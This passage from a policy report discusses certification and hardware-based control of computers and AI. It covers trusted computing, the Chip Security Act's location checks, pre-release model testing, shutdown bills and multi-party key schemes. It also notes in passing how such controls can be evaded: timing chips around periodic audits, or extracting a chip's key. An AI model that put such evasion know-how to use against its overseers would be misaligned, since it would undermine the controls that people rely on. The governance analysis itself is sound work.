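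The group's list of unsolved problems includes software that changes. AI systems and their data change gradually, and a developer may be unable to reproduce the version that an assessor examined. Certification can also discourage repairs. In LWN's *Comments on "Gilmore on the 'computer health certificate' plan"* (2010), a debate among readers of a Linux news site, one programmer gave the example of compilers for the language Ada. Developers run a public test suite, but almost nobody pays for the official certificate, because every bug fix would need a new one on every type of machine. If customers insisted on certified compilers, they would get older ones with more bugs.

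### Trusted computing and its critics

In 1999 a group of companies including Microsoft, Intel and IBM formed an alliance to put a security chip in ordinary PCs. This became the Trusted Platform Module, the kind of chip that AICert uses to sign its training certificates. In 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a plan for a protected area inside Windows PCs that could prove to outsiders which program was running there. Supporters argued that viruses could not steal passwords from such an area, and that a company could check an employee's computer before letting it into the network.

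Critics objected that the design would protect the computer against its owner. The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson pointed out that whoever receives a report can set conditions. A word processor could encrypt documents so that no rival's program could open them. A music company could stop selling to anyone without approved software, and a court could order a banned document deleted from every machine. Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement, called the design "treacherous computing".

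Researchers at IBM replied that the chip only stored keys and recorded what had loaded, that it couldn't block anything, and that owners could switch it off. They were right about the chip, but an owner who switched it off would lose access to every service that required a report of what had loaded.

In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, suggested a compromise called owner override. An owner sitting at the machine could order the chip to sign a report describing different software from what was really running. A virus could not do this, so the protection against viruses would survive, but outsiders could not use the reports to dictate which programs the owner ran. This is a clever answer for home computers, but it would defeat the purpose of a certification scheme, where the owner is the person the certifier needs to check. Anyone who wants such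 a scheme therefore has to defend the feature that the critics attacked, reports the owner cannot falsify, and that is easier to do for a company's data centre than for a laptop.

Microsoft abandoned most of Palladium, but the chip spread, and Windows 11, released in 2021, requires it. The argument resumed in 2012, when new Windows PCs began to block unsigned start-up software. Makers of Linux needed Microsoft's signature for their systems to start on these PCs under the default settings. Microsoft required manufacturers of ordinary PCs to let owners turn the check off or install their own keys, but forbade this on ARM tablets.

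In October 2010, Scott Charney, a Microsoft vice president, proposed a broader plan, comparing infected computers to people with infectious diseases. A dangerous device "should be cleaned before it is allowed unfettered access to the Internet", as Route Fifty's *Can a public health approach cure the Internet?* (2010) quotes the proposal. A computer would have to present a "health certificate" confirming that it had current security patches, a properly configured firewall, an up-to-date antivirus program and no known infection (Dillinger, *Computer "health certificate" plan indistinguishable from Denial*, 2010).

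Horowitz (2010) reported that Charney wanted governments to isolate unprotected computers by law. But according to The Mac Observer's *Microsoft Proposes PC Health Certificate for Internet Access*, the underlying paper favored voluntary action and market forces, with governments stepping in if those failed. The paper also argued that a device's health could be checked without revealing its contents or its owner's identity.

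John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, expected the certificates to come from Intel and Microsoft and to work only on machines with "Treacherous Computing" hardware. He worried that internet providers would cut off everyone else or slow them to a crawl (Gilmore 2010, *Gilmore on the "computer health certificate" plan*). The security researcher Peter Gutmann was calmer, noting that companies had used such certificates for years to manage office PCs, even to check that staff had the corporate desktop background (Gutmann 2010, *Computer "health certificate" plan*). Unlike those companies, though, an internet provider doesn't own the computers its customers use.

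LWN's readers argued over whether software could have something like a building code. One objected that attackers switch to whatever a code leaves out, whereas gravity stays the same when a code makes houses stronger. Another answered that firewalls and limits on failed logins plainly make a machine safer, even though nobody can prove that it is secure. Both are right, and the disagreement is over how far a partial improvement can justify compulsory rules.

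By February 2011, Charney had changed the plan so that users, instead of internet providers, would control the health claims. Dark Reading's *RSA* quotes Charney as saying, "It's not about gating people's access to the Internet." Charney (2011), in *Advancing the Idea of Collective Action to Improve Internet Security and Privacy*, gives the example of a bank that encourages its customers to keep their devices healthy. This is much less coercive than disconnection, at least while other banks don't ask the same of their customers.

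### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring security checks on exported AI chips, though the checks concern where a chip is, not what it runs. The Chip Security Act aims to reveal whether smugglers have diverted chips to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version of the bill offered for the annual defence bill in June, gives the Secretary of Commerce four options:

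- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips should be
- periodic statements from a US-based company, or another entity the Secretary trusts, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks based on timed replies to a trusted server
- any other method that the Secretary finds convincing

The Secretary would have 210 days to report to Congress and a year to issue the final rule. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the US. The text does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, location-based blocking or hardware changes, but it does not ban them either. After two years, the Secretary may start to require "enhanced" mechanisms.

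The bill has become weaker over time. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, finds that the main deadline grew from 180 days in the original text of May 2025 to a year in the text that a House committee approved in March. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a smuggler could bring the chips back in time for the visit, much as PIP could prepare for its inspectors. The March text required the final rule to include a duty to report chips that fail a check, but under the June text the rule only "may" include one.

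The industry doubts that the mechanisms would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) rejects mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. In a joint letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked Congress to have the standards agency NIST and the industry evaluate the technology first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that Nvidia had already called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes ran on its H100 chips. It also objected to the demand for global testing before any requirement, arguing that companies can't test at that scale without deploying the checks.

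Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill and used to design chips as a physicist, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia had conceded in private that chip tracking is feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the interview, Foster recalled the company's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. This is one side's recollection, but it is consistent with the prototypes. Feasibility is also the easier question, because a feasible location check can still fail against somebody who has extracted the chip's key.

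The Chip Security Act would cost the government little and has broad support. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would need ten extra officials and cost $12 million up to 2031. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records a committee vote of 42 to 0. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed a group of chip bills. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that by 9 December the Act was in the House's final version of the defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days.

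Foster wants to go further. In 2025 Reuters reported that Foster planned rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Foster now intends to introduce a bill next year that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip would have to pass a licence check before it could connect. Such a law would create a power to refuse machines and their owners, but it would not check individual programs.

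### Voluntary testing that works like a licence

For AI models, the US government has gained a similar power without a new law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

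Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that skips the voluntary test now knows that the government can take its product off the market, so releasing a major model without approval would be reckless, regardless of the order's wording on licences.

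Every certification proposal includes a public rule, but this system has none because the government has not published the framework. Conner lists basic questions that remain open, including which models the framework covers and whether a company may also share a model with a foreign government. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

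Legal commentators disagree about the remedy. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking, with its checks on officials. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers it a workable framework but regrets that it is not mandatory. A law could satisfy both if it made testing compulsory, published the standard and let companies challenge a refusal in court.

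Congress is also considering a July bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene after release by ordering developers to slow or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train. Fines could reach $20 million a day (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*).

### Captured certifiers and small developers

A certifier that depends on the companies it checks has a reason to please them. Boeing's employees did much of the regulator's work, and PIP paid its own notified body. The risk is greater in AI because few companies build the most advanced models. A certifier that loses one of them as a client may lose much of its income, and its experts may hope to work for one of these companies later.

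The best remedy is to change who chooses and pays the assessor. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories had hired their own pollution auditors. For one group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories they audited then polluted less. A government could run AI audits in the same way, although remeasuring a chimney's emissions is much easier than repeating an assessment of a language model.

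Anybody can run a proof checker on a published formal proof, so a bribed certifier could not pass an invalid one for long. The certifier could still accept a specification that demands too little, and a company would probably focus its lobbying on the specification.

The second worry is cost. An LWN reader argued that amateurs could not afford to comply with any rules for software strict enough to be useful. Even identity checks can provoke protest. In 2025 Google announced that most Android phones would begin to block apps from developers who had not registered with it, starting in four countries in September 2026. After independent developers objected, Google promised experienced users a way to bypass the block.

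Certification by proof is better for small developers than certification by signature, because a machine can check a proof without identifying who wrote the program. Proofs have also become much cheaper, and everyone who runs the same binary can use the same published proof. Lawmakers can also leave small projects out of the rules. The Chip Security Act covers only chips for data centres, and the EU's AI Act exempts most free and open-source AI systems unless they have a high-risk or prohibited use.

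Large open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to deal with. Their developers often earn nothing from a copy and cannot recall it, so they are poorly placed to answer for what users do. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that a series of rulings has left the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

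### When governments abuse the power to refuse

A state that can make machines refuse dangerous programs can also make them refuse programs it dislikes. In 2017 Apple removed apps that circumvent internet censorship from its Chinese app store because the government required it. In 2019 it removed an app that protesters in Hong Kong used to track the police. These removals were effective because Apple's approval system, built largely for security, left most iPhone owners no other practical way to install the apps.

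Defenders of certification can answer that other dangerous powers exist under legal safeguards. An LWN reader pointed to doctors in the British health service, who can detain people with severe mental illness, and argued that the right of appeal is what matters. Film censorship in the US is a closer precedent. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that a censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof, and that any ban before the judgment had to be brief. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections.

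For certified machines, this would mean a published reason for every refusal, a short deadline and an independent judge. A public log of refusals would also show whether a government was blocking messaging apps under a rule about biological weapons. These safeguards depend on the courts, so they would do little where judges obey the government, and judges elsewhere often defer to officials on national security. Keeping the scheme off personal devices altogether would help more. A rule confined to the largest AI data centres gives a censor no direct control over what people run on their phones.

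### Foreign buyers and countries outside the scheme

Customers abroad have reason to fear a chip that the US government could control. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chip, after US lawmakers called for location tracking. Nvidia denied there were any backdoors. A year later, when Congress moved to add three chip bills to the defence bill, China denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

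Commentators outside China share the concern. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that a government mandate would suggest growing US control over American AI technology, even though companies may have good commercial reasons to track chips themselves. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a draft of the bill includes several safeguards but still poses a risk to the trust on which US chip exports depend.

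In a letter described by NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, six companies that support the bill predict that verification will instead bring more sales and faster export approvals, because sellers could show where their chips had gone. This is plausible for buyers the US would otherwise refuse, but buyers who can already get chips freely gain much less. Open designs and inspections of sample chips might reassure those buyers.

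Some countries will stay outside the system, however it is designed. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stresses that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so controls have to act at other chokepoints. Advanced chips are the obvious chokepoint, but only while a few countries dominate their production. Huizenga's text allows for this by letting the Secretary waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on US competitiveness, if they conflict with national security, and if other export powers have also failed to deal with a sufficient supply of foreign chips that escape the requirements.

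The text also gives countries a reason to cooperate. The Secretary may recommend looser export rules for chips that carry the security mechanisms, so a country that accepts checks would get better access to chips. That is a good offer for a country that needs imports, but not for one that expects to make its own chips soon.

### Dividing the keys and voting on the rules

People also disagree about what the rules should require. Governments might agree that nobody should train a very large model in secret, or that a DNA synthesis machine should make only signed sequences, even if they could never agree on a definition of fairness. A scheme can start with such rules and leave contested ones to national law. This keeps the scheme small, but it would not cover many of the harms that worry people.

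Even a narrow scheme needs someone to hold the keys. If n parties hold one key each and a change needs k signatures, any k of them can impose a change, and any n − k + 1 can block one. In the earlier example of five governments and three required signatures, both numbers are three. If a change needs all five, a single party has a veto. Dividing the keys also protects against theft. Suppose a thief has a 5 per cent chance of obtaining each key, independently of the others. The chance of getting at least three of the five is

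10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12 per cent.

That is about a fortieth of the risk with a single key. The calculation fails if the holders are not independent, as the US government found with the Clipper chip in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls but let the authorities decrypt them with a stored key. The government split each key between two agencies so that neither could use it alone. But both agencies belonged to the same government, so the split did little to reassure foreign buyers or American critics, and the plan collapsed within a few years.

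The master signing key for the internet's address system is a better example. Since 2010 the organisation ICANN has kept it in secure devices at two sites in the US. Each site has seven keyholders from around the world, and at least three of them must be present before staff can use the key. ICANN films these ceremonies and publishes the recordings. But the keyholders only confirm that staff are following an agreed procedure, which is easier than the task facing governments if they held the keys to AI chips, because they would be deciding what their rivals may do.

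If a guarantee processor needs regular signed updates to keep running, enough key holders could stop every chip by refusing to sign. The processor could instead continue under the last agreed rules, which would remove that threat but let an owner avoid a stricter rule by cutting the machine off from updates. Designers could reduce both dangers with a long grace period and by requiring different numbers of signatures for different decisions. For instance, two of five holders might be able to suspend one certificate for a week, while a new rule would need four.

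A treaty could set the voting rules, as the Montreal Protocol of 1987 does for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members try to agree unanimously on faster cuts to chemicals that the treaty already covers. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, if it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision also binds the countries that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Under a similar treaty on AI chips, members could vote to tighten an existing limit on training runs, but a rule on a new subject would bind only the countries that accepted it.

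Tegmark and Omohundro's meta-contracts would build such a voting procedure into the machines. Hardware would apply the result without waiting for each government to pass a law, which would also make leaving harder. A country can quit an ordinary treaty and stop obeying it, but if it quit a meta-contract, its chips would still accept only the remaining members' signatures. Few governments would buy such chips without first settling what happens to the chips when a member leaves. If the chips unlock, any member can escape the rules by leaving, and if they stop working, the other members control whether that country's data centres can run.
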